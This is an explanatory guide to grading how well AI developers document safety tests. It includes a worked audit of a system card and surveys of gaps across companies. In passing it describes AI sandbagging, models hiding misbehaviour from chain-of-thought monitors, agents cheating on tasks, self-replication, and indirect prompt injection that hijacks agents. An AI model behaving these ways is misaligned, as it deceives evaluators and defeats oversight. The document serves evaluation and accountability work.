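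Suppose a developer gives its model 500 questions from school chemistry exams and documents everything: the questions, the answer key, the prompts, the number of runs and the scores of human pupils. The test deserves a 3 for reporting, but neither a 60% nor a 95% score would be much evidence about whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent. If the developer cites the result as evidence that the model couldn't, the entry for support should be "leaves open".

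Conversely, a developer might run an excellent uplift study over several months but publish only the headline figure, for fear that the details would help an attacker. The cell gets a 2. Government reviewers who have read the full study may be right to rely on it, but the public can't check it.

If developers care about the grade for its own sake, they may prefer tests that are easy to document. A study with human participants is often better evidence than a multiple-choice benchmark, but it takes much more explaining. Keeping the entry for support next to the grade makes it harder to present an easily documented test as a strong one. Thorough documentation also takes time, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that it is an extra burden on evaluators already short of resources, particularly in small organisations.

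### Combining several grades in one cell

Many cells contain more than one test, so the auditor has to decide which single grade to put in the table. Suppose a criminal group can break into a company either by finding a flaw in its software or by tricking an employee into giving up a password. The developer has published a thorough test of its model's ability to find software flaws (grade 3) and vaguely mentioned another (grade 1). The auditor found nothing on tricking employees (grade 0).

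| Rule | Grade for the cell |
|---|---|
| Best test | 3 |
| Mean | 1.3 |
| Weakest link | 0 |

The mean is the worst choice. Without the vague mention it would be 1.5, so the developer would lower its own grade by publishing more. The mean also treats the steps between grades as equal, although going from a mention to a result may not be worth the same as going from a poorly described result to a clear one. And it can hide the gaps the auditor is looking for. In Staufer and colleagues' table, METR's reports on o1 and a Claude model both average 0.78, but only the o1 report contains anything about access. The Claude report reaches the same mean because it describes its limitations more fully.

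When a cell contains several tests of the same capability, its grade should follow the strongest test, because a weak test doesn't make a strong one less informative. When the tests cover different capabilities, the grade depends on how the threat combines them. If an attacker can use either of two routes, the grade should follow the route with the weaker evidence, since the model may help with a route that hasn't been tested. If the attacker needs both capabilities, one after the other, a sound result showing that the model can't help with one of them may be enough, provided that the attacker can't manage that step without the model.

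The number in the table should still be the grade of the best test. Otherwise the cell in the example would count as empty, even though the search found a good result. The lowest grade among the routes goes beside the best grade, as in "3, weakest route 0", so readers can see that good evidence exists but that there is none for part of the threat.

The two rules can give opposite impressions of the same documents. Under the best-test rule, the three spring 2025 cards at least partly met 16 of 23 STREAM criteria, but under the weakest-link rule, none of them provided enough information for independent scrutiny.

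### Coverage as a percentage

Readers often want one figure for the whole matrix. If *g* is the grade of a cell and *w* is a weight for its importance, the coverage of all applicable cells is:

coverage = sum of (*w* × *g*) / (3 × sum of *w*)

The 3 in the formula is the highest possible grade, so a matrix with a 3 in every cell scores 100%. The auditor should set the weights before grading, because afterward they will be tempted to give low weights to the cells that turned out to be empty. The table applies the formula to two invented developers, with a weight of 3 for the cells the auditor considers most dangerous.

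| Cell | Weight | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, chat | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Weapons, agent | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cyberattack, chat | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cyberattack, agent | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Influence campaign, chat | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Influence campaign, agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Weighted coverage | | 50% | 50% |

Both developers score 18 out of 36 points, but on very different evidence. Developer B has published four results that a reader can interpret, but nothing on what its model could do as an agent in the two most dangerous areas. Although Developer A has mentioned every combination, it has published no results that a reader can interpret, and six of its points come from two vague sentences about tests of agents. If a mention without a result earned no points, A's coverage would fall to 33%, while B's would stay at 50%.

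The result also depends on the weights. With equal weights, A would have 56% and B 67%, because B's empty cells would count for less. No choice of weights is neutral, since even equal weights imply that an influence campaign is as serious as a biological attack. The auditor should publish the weights and also give the result with equal weights.

Reporting how many cells have each grade, and naming the empty ones, is more informative than the percentage. Developer B, for example, has four cells at 3 and two at 0. If the percentage appears at all, it should follow these counts, with a reminder that it measures published evidence, not safety.

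## A worked audit of a current system card

The published evidence on one family of models is often spread over several documents. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI published an update card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes them as mid-priced and lower-tier models for common business tasks. The family's first card, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), covers its most capable model. Two more followed in the autumn, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

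| Date in 2026 | Document | Model or product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Astra card | GPT-6 Astra |
| 22 September | Appendix to the Astra card | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | Appendix to the Astra card | Dots, always-on agents that run on Astra |
| 7 October | Separate update card | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 26 October | Addendum with its own page | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 card | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

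An auditor may not find all of these in a catalogue. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 cards, includes GPT-6 Astra but none of the other models in the table.

The audit below is a first pass over the parent document. It covers the Astra card from the safety overview to OpenAI's own prompt injection tests, along with the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It does not yet cover the card's later chapters, its appendices or the results in the October card. Cells with no evidence so far are therefore marked "open" rather than 0, because a 0 means that a full search found nothing.

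The other grades are minimums. A cell takes the grade of its best test, so further reading can raise a grade but can lower it only by exposing a coding mistake. The grades are judgments made for this reference, and no second coder has checked them.

### Fixing the version

OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month, according to the card's change log. On 9 September OpenAI rewrote the section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a comparison plot. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. It also updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. An auditor who read the card on 8 September would have recorded different scores from one who read it on 23 September. This audit uses the version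 that includes the 29 September changes.

The comparison scores can also change. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, and so may differ from those published at launch. An auditor should always copy both scores from the same table rather than take one from an older card.

### The filled table

This audit uses the rows and columns of the working layout. OpenAI offers Astra through ChatGPT, its API and Amazon's cloud service but hasn't released the weights, so the last column doesn't apply and 18 cells remain.

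| Threat | Chat | Tool use through an API | Agent with network access | Internal use by the developer | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider makes a chemical or biological weapon | 2: refusal of jailbreak prompts | Open | Open | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Cyberattack, by an outsider or the model itself | 2: refusal of jailbreak prompts | 2: score on ExploitBench | 1: "Critical" rating | Open | Not applicable |
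| Outsider runs an influence campaign | Open | Open | Open | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Humans lose control of the model | Open | 2: test of staying within scope | 1: claim of safer behaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol | 2: flags in simulated coding tasks | Not applicable |
| The developer's AI research outruns its oversight | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Open | Not applicable |
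| Members of the public come to harm in ordinary use | 2: tests for users under 18 | 2: prompt injection | 1: claim of fewer destructive actions | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Two of the 2s come from the launch page. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but the page doesn't give the number of tasks or the tools the model could use. The result gets only a 2, but it is strong evidence of danger, since weak elicitation can't explain a perfect score. The page also describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Without the number of runs, the 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate. In its September changes to the card's alignment chapter, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures doesn't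 establish reliability across settings. Neither test's description mentions network access, so both went under tool use.

The 1s in the agent column come from the card's safety overview, where OpenAI states two conclusions without scores. The first is Astra's "Critical" cyber rating, which concerns attacks without human direction. The second is that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions when browsing or using a computer. OpenAI's examples include unauthorised transactions, data loss and getting around controls, so the second conclusion counts in two rows.

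### Three cells in detail

| | Weapons, chat | Loss of control, internal use | Influence campaign, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | "a fixed set of challenging adversarial prompts" | "roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior" | None so far |
| Elicitation | Automated attackers wrote the prompts; no level, because this is a test of safeguards | Simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks; no level, because this is a test of propensity | None so far |
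| Safeguard state | Refusal training on, production filters off | Not reported in the overview | None so far |
| Grade | 2, close to 3 | 2 | Open |

**Weapons in chat.** The jailbreak test is the best documented of the three. OpenAI gives the subjects (biology, violence and cybersecurity), the source of the prompts, the safeguard state, the share of attacks that each model refused, 95% confidence intervals and the scores of two earlier models. Only the number of prompts is missing, and readers can estimate it from the intervals. For example, if a model refused 95% of the prompts, with a margin of two percentage points either way, there would be about 0.95 × 0.05 × (1.96 / 0.02)², or 460, prompts. A second coder could reasonably give this test a 3.

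The comparison with earlier models is weaker than it looks. OpenAI told the automated attackers to break past GPT models, and it acknowledges that this is why those models score lower. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each fails on an independently chosen random tenth of all prompts. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the old model failed on, the old model refuses 0% of them and the new one refuses about 90%, although neither is safer. OpenAI's selection was probably less extreme, and half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to generate training data. But this test alone doesn't show how much more robust Astra is.

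OpenAI's other jailbreak test is better evidence of improvement. Its attackers adapt to the model's answers over several turns and differ considerably from those used in training. When attackers get *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it withholds harmful help in all *n*. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well.

For loss of control in internal use, the overview reports a ratio without the counts behind it. If GPT-5.6 Sol received 100 flags and Astra 50, the difference is almost certainly real. If the counts were 10 and 5, two models with the same underlying flag rate would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

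A second reason for doubt is that, according to the same overview, Astra controls its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. If the system that raised the flags relies on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from misbehaviour becoming harder to see. However, OpenAI's evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and OpenAI's other alignment tests also favour Astra. The improvement may well be real, but the entry for support is "leaves open".

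**Influence campaigns by an agent.** Before entering a 0 in this cell, the auditor has to check the card's later chapters and both appendices, even though harmful manipulation isn't a tracked category in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The appendix on dots matters most, because an always-on agent could run accounts for weeks. The next step is to check outside evaluations. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests with 78 model reports, includes harmful manipulation among its risk areas.

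### Tests that fit no row

Some of OpenAI's tests have no obvious place in the table because none of its six rows covers a person who uses the model to attack or defraud someone by ordinary means. Violence comes up in difficult conversations where the user's intent emerges gradually, in the jailbreak set, and in agent tests with requests to help plan an attack. Those agent tests also include fraud.

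Forcing these tests into the row on ordinary use would make that row look better covered than it is. Adding a row now would tailor the matrix to the card under audit, which the auditor tried to avoid by choosing the threats first. It is best to list the unplaced tests next to the table and consider a new row for the next audit, before anyone reads the next card.

Prompt injection is harder to place in a single row. In an indirect injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an agent will follow them instead of its user's request. The test is in the row on ordinary use because a hijacked agent could send a user's private files to a stranger. But the agent could also break into a company's systems, which would put the test in the cyberattack row.

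OpenAI reports that the average success rate in resisting indirect attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts are independent, an attacker would now need about 330 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, compared with about 18 before. That is a large improvement, but an automated attacker can easily make 330 attempts. The description doesn't give the number of attacks in the test, so the grade is 2.

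### Counting the cells

Ten of the 18 cells score at least 1, seven score at least 2, and none scores 3. The table below shows how these counts change under other reasonable choices.

| Choice | Applicable cells | Grade 1 or higher | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As graded above | 18 | 10 (56%) | 7 (39%) | 0 |
| Launch page left out | 18 | 8 (44%) | 5 (28%) | 0 |
| Prompt injection moved to the cyberattack row | 18 | 9 (50%) | 6 (33%) | 0 |
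| Jailbreak prompts graded 3 | 18 | 10 (56%) | 7 (39%) | 2 (11%) |
| Theft of the weights included | 20 | 10 (50%) | 7 (35%) | 0 |
| Row on ordinary use split in two | 21 | 10 (48%) | 7 (33%) | 0 |

The last line separates harm to vulnerable users from discrimination and privacy harm. The tests for users under 18 belong only to the first category, and the evidence on prompt injection and destructive actions belongs mainly to the second. Splitting the row adds three applicable cells but no new evidence.

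More than half the cells have some evidence under only two of the six choices, so that conclusion is not safe. The number of 3s depends on a single judgment about the jailbreak prompts. Under every choice, the evidence on weapons so far covers only chat, and the chapters covered contain nothing on influence campaigns.

The percentages are also minimums. If the rest of the card filled all eight open cells, the share with at least a 1 would reach 100%, so the first line should read "between 56% and 100%". A range that wide is of little use for ranking developers. If an unfinished audit of another company gave 40% to 70%, the ranges would overlap and nobody could say which company had published more.

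### Evidence inherited from another model

A developer that updates a model or releases a smaller one rarely repeats every test. An auditor who fills gaps with results from the parent model should mark them as inherited and count them separately. If somebody copied the table above into an audit of GPT-6 Sol, it would show ten cells of inherited evidence, and Sol's own coverage would be zero.

Astra's failures carry over to Sol more readily than its high scores. OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* that it trained the two models with methods similar to Astra's, and Franzen reports that they are less powerful than Astra. If Astra failed a well-elicited test, that would therefore be fair evidence that Sol would fail it too, unless Sol had extra training in that subject. But Astra's "Critical" cyber rating is consistent with Sol being nearly as dangerous or much less so.

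Refusals and honesty are even harder to infer from a sibling model, because a smaller model may behave better or worse than a larger one. Gray Swan runs the same benchmarks on many models, so its results show how much siblings can differ. The jailbreak columns give the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards, and the last column gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task.

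| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The small gap between OpenAI's two models grows with repeated attempts. An attacker who made ten independent attempts to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against Astra and 21% against Sol. Google's models differ more. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report is dated six days before Neon's, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice Neon's rate, so an auditor who used one model's result for the other would be badly wrong.

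Even two models with the same name may need separate entries. OpenAI's August 2026 update card for GPT-5.6 introduced new versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT, while users of the coding tool Codex and of ChatGPT Work stayed on the July versions. OpenAI reran its biological tests on the August models, and each exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for "High" capability. For the safeguards against biological and cyber misuse, the card refers readers to the original GPT-5.6 card. The capability results therefore count as the August models' own, and the account of those safeguards counts as inherited.

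In that card, OpenAI reports that the models exceeded the thresholds on neither of two tests for "Critical" biological capability, but the card's overview lists three tests under that heading. One of the three may have no threshold, or it may be left over from another version. The auditor should ask OpenAI about the discrepancy.

The other, more serious point is that OpenAI ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning setting, to match most use, and its capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. Each choice makes sense alone, but paying ChatGPT users got a slider that controls how much effort Sol puts into a response. Someone who turns it up gets more of the capability that OpenAI measured, while the safety scores still come from the lowest setting. The two results belong in separate records, each noting the reasoning effort used.

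The October card for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has separate headings for jailbreaks, prompt injection, users under 18, mental health and several kinds of deception. Anyone completing the audit for those models should check these sections before using a number from the Astra card, though a heading alone isn't enough for a grade. The Astra card and the Terra addendum also have a section on the safety of the model's actions as an agent, between the sections on users under 18 and on images. The October card's contents list has no section between those two. The agent results may be elsewhere in the card, or OpenAI may be relying on earlier ones.

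### Recomputing a score

An auditor can check a card's arithmetic when the card includes enough detail. Long answers tend to score better on HealthBench, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. In the August card, it subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same amount for every 500 below. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.1 with answers averaging 1,514 characters, which is 486 below 2,000. The adjustment is 2.99 × 486 / 500 = 2.9, so the adjusted score is 55.0, which matches the published score.

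OpenAI reports an adjusted gain of 3.6 points over GPT-5.5 Instant. The gain was 1.2 points before the adjustment, so two-thirds of it comes from shorter answers. On HealthBench Professional, which covers use by clinicians, the adjustment only changes the gain from 15.9 points to 15.6. Rewarding brevity is defensible, but a reader who wants to know whether the medical content improved should look at both the adjusted and unadjusted gains. This is one of the more transparent results in the card, but it gets a 2 under the grading rules because OpenAI reports neither a margin of error nor the number of runs.

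### Comparing developers on cyberattack

Comparing developers works best when their models have taken the same test. Gray Swan's figures allow this for weapons and part of the loss-of-control row, and both GPT-6.2 models did better than Gemini 4 Neon on all three measures. The tracker's four catastrophic risk areas are chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It has a general security category but none for cyberattack, so an auditor comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the cyberattack row has to start with the companies' own cards.

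ExploitBench won't settle the comparison, because once a model scores 100%, the test can show that another model is worse but not that it is better. Before comparing results from different cards, the auditor should check that the safeguard state, the tools and the number of attempts match. If OpenAI reported a score with refusals switched off and Google reported one with them on, the difference would mostly reflect the refusals. When the settings differ, the auditor can still put the two grades side by side, but not the scores.

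The record should also cover Gray Swan's independence. Gray Swan publishes a policy on independence, but it also worked with OpenAI on prompt injection tests for the Astra card. Readers should know about that work, though it is no reason to dismiss Gray Swan's results.

### Limits that more reading would not remove

Reading every chapter would fill many of the open cells, but some questions would remain, including how well the safeguards work together. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on the model without its production classifiers, and says that the classifiers make harmful help much harder to get. Suppose the model refuses 95% of attacks and a classifier, tested separately, catches 90%. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get through both, but if every attack that fools the model also fools the classifier, 5% do. Separate results for the two layers can't distinguish these cases,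 so the public would need a test of the whole system.

A low score may also mean that the model deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. It has not reported that Astra does so on its own, and the perfect ExploitBench score shows that Astra didn't hold back there. For a low score on another dangerous ability, outsiders have only the developer's word that the model tried, and the developer's own monitors might have missed deliberate underperformance.

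## Which risks have little or no published evidence

The gaps in the Astra audit could be specific to OpenAI or common across the industry. Two surveys of many developers help show which, one covering social impacts such as bias and energy use and the other mainly covering catastrophic risks. Independent testers have filled some of the gaps developers leave, but rarely for every model.

### Social impacts

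In the final version of their study, Reuel and colleagues looked for seven impacts in 248 third-party sources and 186 reports that developers issued with their models. Four of these impacts belong in the row on ordinary use: bias, privacy, sensitive content and unequal performance across groups. The other three are environmental impact, financial cost and the labour of people who label data and moderate content. They come from building and running a model, so they have no row in the working layout.

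The average scores below come from the November 2025 preprint, which had fewer outside sources. Reuel and colleagues gave first-party reports an average of 0.72 on the 0–3 scale and third-party reports an average of 2.62. Readers can calculate figures for each impact from the preprint's breakdowns by quarter and region.

| Impact | Developers' average score at release | Outside evaluations | Their average score |
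|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 0.90 | 1,192 | 2.7 |
| Unequal performance | 0.70 | 290 | 3.0 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 0.69 | 360 | 2.8 |
| Environmental cost | 0.65 | 132 | 2.4 |
| Financial cost | 0.54 | 160 | 1.0 |
| Privacy | 0.27 | 136 | 2.5 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.12 | 0 | None |

Labour is the clearest gap. Only 12.12% of first-party reports covered it at all, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluation of it for any developer, although their narrow search terms may have missed some. Outsiders can't easily fill this gap because only the developer knows how many people it employed, in which countries and for which tasks. But developers can report these facts. Google's PaLM 2 scored 3 for labour in 2023, while none of the Llama releases that Reuel and colleagues compared scored above 0.

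Outside evaluators also focus on popular models. About 69% of the evaluations cover models from North American developers, and only four cover models from South and Central Asia.

Reuel and colleagues report that developers' coverage of bias and environmental cost has declined. The quarterly scores strongly support this for environmental cost, where the average score was 1.59 for releases in 2022, 0.58 in 2023, 0.65 in 2024 and 0.23 in the first three quarters of 2025. The evidence on bias is more mixed, because the average fell from 0.87 in 2023 to 0.58 in 2024, but the last quarter in the data, with 11 releases, scored 1.09, the highest since early 2023.

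Industry averages can also change because different companies are releasing models, so comparisons within one company are more reliable. Meta's score for bias fell from 3 for Llama 2 to 1 for Llama 4, while its score for environmental cost was 3 for both models.

### How far outsiders are ahead

The gap between 0.72 and 2.62 exaggerates the difference in coverage. Reuel and colleagues included a developer's release report whether or not it contained an evaluation, so a report that didn't address privacy scored 0. They found third-party sources by searching for evaluations, so a paper without one would rarely enter the average.

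Suppose developers publish a detailed privacy test for two of ten models and nothing for the other eight, and outsiders do the same. Coverage is identical, but the developers' average is 0.6 because the eight models without a test count as zeros. The outsiders' average is 3.0 because the search finds only the two tests, so the other eight models are left out.

The preprint's average leaves out missing evaluations, since weighting each regional score by its number of evaluations (2,270 in total) gives 2.62 without adding any zeros. More than half of those evaluations cover sensitive content. If the seven impacts count equally and labour counts as 0, the outsiders' average drops to about 2.1. Reuel and colleagues also found the gap in a regression that allowed for differences between developers and years, but a regression on the same sources can't include evaluations that nobody published.

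A fairer comparison is how often each side published nothing. The preprint gives separate figures for 16 developers on seven impacts, or 112 combinations. Outsiders published no evaluation for 36 of these, and developers scored 0 on 29. Developers did slightly better by this measure, but it favors them because a single vague sentence in one of many reports is enough to avoid a 0.

Outside evaluators of a model's social impact usually publish enough detail for a reader to interpret the result, but developers usually don't. Outside evaluations also don't always cover what the developer left out. For example, neither Anthropic nor outside evaluators had published anything on the environmental impact or labour behind its models.

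### Catastrophic risks, company by company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more useful for the other five rows. The Summer edition covers nine companies and uses evidence available to 3 June 2026. Six of its 37 indicators concern risk assessment, including dangerous capability tests, elicitation, human uplift trials and outside testing.

Seven experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every subject. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These grades are judgments, since each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute is also an advocate whose mission is to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Another part of its index includes an indicator for whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development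 of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

The evidence that the institute gave its reviewers is more useful for a coverage matrix than the grades. The table below summarises what the institute found in the reports from the five companies with substantial tests.

| Company and model | Biology and chemistry | Cyberattack | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Red teaming by 11 specialists, long virology tasks, DNA design | Hacking challenges, reproducing known flaws, attacks on Firefox | Biology: tools, extended thinking, helpful-only versions. Cyber: default settings without extended thinking |
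| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 350 virology questions, laboratory troubleshooting, protein and DNA design | Hacking challenges, 15 simulated networks, search for flaws in well-defended software | Agent tools, a version with fewer refusals for cyber, up to 12 attempts at hacking challenges |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multiple-choice and open questions, red teaming compared with web search | Two sets of attack challenges | Biology: the Deep Think reasoning mode. Cyber: an agent with a command line and web search |
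| Meta, Muse Spark | Scientific knowledge, laboratory troubleshooting, agent tasks | Hacking challenges, social engineering | Helpful-only version. Sensitive biology tests without outside tools. Cyber: an agent with a command line |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Benchmarks of knowledge, protocols and cloning | Two benchmarks | None listed |

The first four companies therefore have evidence in both rows, but its strength varies. Meta describes its biology results from tests without tools as a lower bound. Anthropic's model solved 96% of one set of hacking challenges on the first attempt, and the company acknowledges that such tests are nearly saturated. xAI reports benchmark scores and comparisons with other models, but the reviewers thought its elicitation was weak.

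The institute found no tests in either row for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral. It found no details of any biology test for Z.ai, but the company's GLM-5 report includes a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find vulnerabilities in real software. The institute says this score is unrelated to risk assessment, yet it counts CyberGym among Anthropic's cyber evaluations, as the Future of Life Institute also did in the previous edition. A coverage matrix should treat both companies alike, because the score is a result about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities even if Z.ai published it to advertise the model. Without details of the tools or the number of attempts, the result would get a 2.

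The evidence is thinner on the other three threats. On AI research, reviewers praised Anthropic's tests and their elicitation but found no data from xAI. Even Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.7 had not reached its threshold depends partly on judgment. One reason, supported by a measurement, was that the company saw no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The other was its Responsible Scaling Officer's opinion, based on using the model, that it was not close to replacing senior researchers.

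On loss of control, one reviewer singled out Anthropic again for its tests of scheming and misalignment. OpenAI and Google have also published results, including the Astra tests in the previous section and Google's 2025 tests of situational awareness. A company with a failing grade may still have published some evidence on this risk. In the index's section on current harms, reviewers credited Alibaba Cloud with being open about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour.

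Manipulation has the least evidence of the five. The reviewers noted that Meta had left it out of its tests. Google has added manipulation to its safety framework, but that is a commitment rather than a result. OpenAI doesn't track it as a category in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on influence campaigns, but the result was inconclusive.

Human uplift trials are scarce even in the best-covered row. The Future of Life Institute concludes that no company ran one on the flagship model the institute assessed. This seems to contradict its evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which includes preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial. The institute relied partly on a report about Gemini 3 Pro, so the trial probably used an earlier model. If so, it is inherited evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

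All of this describes the models that were current in early June. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced theirs, so an auditor should use the index to decide where to look and take the grades for current models from those models' own cards.

### Chinese releases

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, describes a much larger count of Chinese models by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

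| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A published safety result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

The remaining 13 releases presumably had some disclosure but no result that the researchers could match to a model. They would score at most 1 on the evidence scale. For 22 of the 31 releases with a result, the result came only after launch, too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model on its first day.

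The 3.6% depends heavily on what counts as a release. Chinese companies often publish a model in several sizes, along with versions for particular uses. Suppose the 857 releases belong to families of five, or about 171 families. If each of the 31 results comes from a different family, 18% of families have at least one result. If the companies tested every member of a few families, the 31 results cover only about six families, and the share is still 3.6%. The share could also be anywhere between these two figures.

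Counting each model size separately is reasonable for safeguards, since models in one family can differ in what they refuse. It is less reasonable for a compressed copy or a narrow model that only transcribes speech. The total also includes models from 2021, when few developers anywhere tested for catastrophic risks. A count of each company's most capable model in 2026 would be more relevant to current danger. A comparison with American companies would need to include their minor releases too.

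The companies could have tested their models privately, as the China Economic Review notes. This is likely for some subjects, because China requires security assessments before deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute. But the institute also reports that no binding national rule explicitly addresses the catastrophic risks of frontier models, so private tests may mainly cover other subjects, such as prohibited content.

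Some Chinese test results are public but don't identify the model. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state research institute, has found serious safety and security risks in Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from three companies, but most of its reported results are anonymous. The anonymous results are evidence that the risks exist, but an auditor can't enter them in any model's matrix.

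### What independent testers add

A foreign government's evaluations can fill some of these cells. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits as an agent, and they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. But GLM-5.2 seemed more resistant to jailbreaks and to hijacking by hidden instructions than other Chinese open-weight models. The US government has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones, and that interest should be recorded beside the results. The evaluation still provides findings about a named model, and Z.ai's own reports had left the biology row empty.

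Gray Swan covers many more models, but it doesn't have results for every model on every test. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each include 54 models, while its test of whether agents cheat on ordinary tasks includes 20. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results in the tracker, GPT-6.2 Sol has nine and Gemini 4 Neon has eight. A developer in the tracker may therefore have good evidence for one risk and none for another. The chemical and biological tests are recorded as tests with safeguards on, so they don't show what the models could do without safeguards.

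Gray Swan also runs public competitions. In the one that ended on 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models and succeeded 2.8% of the time. Success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants broke any model, so the average partly reflects who took part, and an experienced attacker would probably succeed more often.

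UK AISI has tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, on subjects that include chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. Its results fill gaps that developers leave, but mostly for the industry as a whole. For example, the success rate on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. UK AISI combined the results to show trends and states that it didn't intend to compare particular models or developers, so an auditor can't use the 60% to grade a particular Claude or Gemini model.

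Its research also includes a human comparison of a kind that companies rarely publish. Non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, a hypothetical figure, the success rate with a model would be about 54%, or between 41% and 66% across the interval. This is substantial evidence of uplift in planning, though writing a feasible protocol is easier than carrying it out. The study belongs in the matrix as background to the weapons row because it doesn't identify which model each person used.

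Sometimes the developer, rather than the tester, publishes the results for a named model. The Future of Life Institute lists UK AISI's cyber tests among the evidence in the cards for both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. An auditor who searched only the tester's website would miss these results.

### The state of each row

The table below shows the usual state of each row for the surveyed companies. "Filled" means that most companies in the index have published results, though not necessarily for every deployment context. The last two rows are the impacts outside the working layout with the clearest evidence that reporting has declined or is absent.

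| Threat or impact | Usual state | Developers' evidence | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapon | Filled, but few uplift trials | Tests from five of nine companies (Future of Life Institute) | Safeguard tests of 54 models (Gray Swan) |
| Cyberattack | Filled | The same five, and one score from Z.ai (Future of Life Institute) | Test of GLM-5.2 (CAISI); combined results (UK AISI) |
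| Influence campaign | Thin or empty | No manipulation tests from Meta (Future of Life Institute) | A separate risk area in the tracker (Gray Swan); combined results on persuasion (UK AISI) |
| Loss of control | Thin | Anthropic's tests singled out for praise (Future of Life Institute) | Cheating tests of 20 models (Gray Swan); combined results on self-replication (UK AISI) |
| AI research outruns oversight | Thin | Strong tests from Anthropic, none from xAI (Future of Life Institute) | Combined results on simplified research tasks (UK AISI) |
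| Harm in ordinary use | Thin from developers, filled by outsiders for popular models | Averages from 0.27 for privacy to 0.90 for sensitive content (Reuel and colleagues) | 1,978 evaluations, mostly of sensitive content (Reuel and colleagues) |
| Environmental cost | Thin and declining | Average of 0.23 in 2025 (Reuel and colleagues) | 132 evaluations (Reuel and colleagues) |
| Data and moderation labour | Empty | Covered in 12.12% of reports (Reuel and colleagues) | None found (Reuel and colleagues) |

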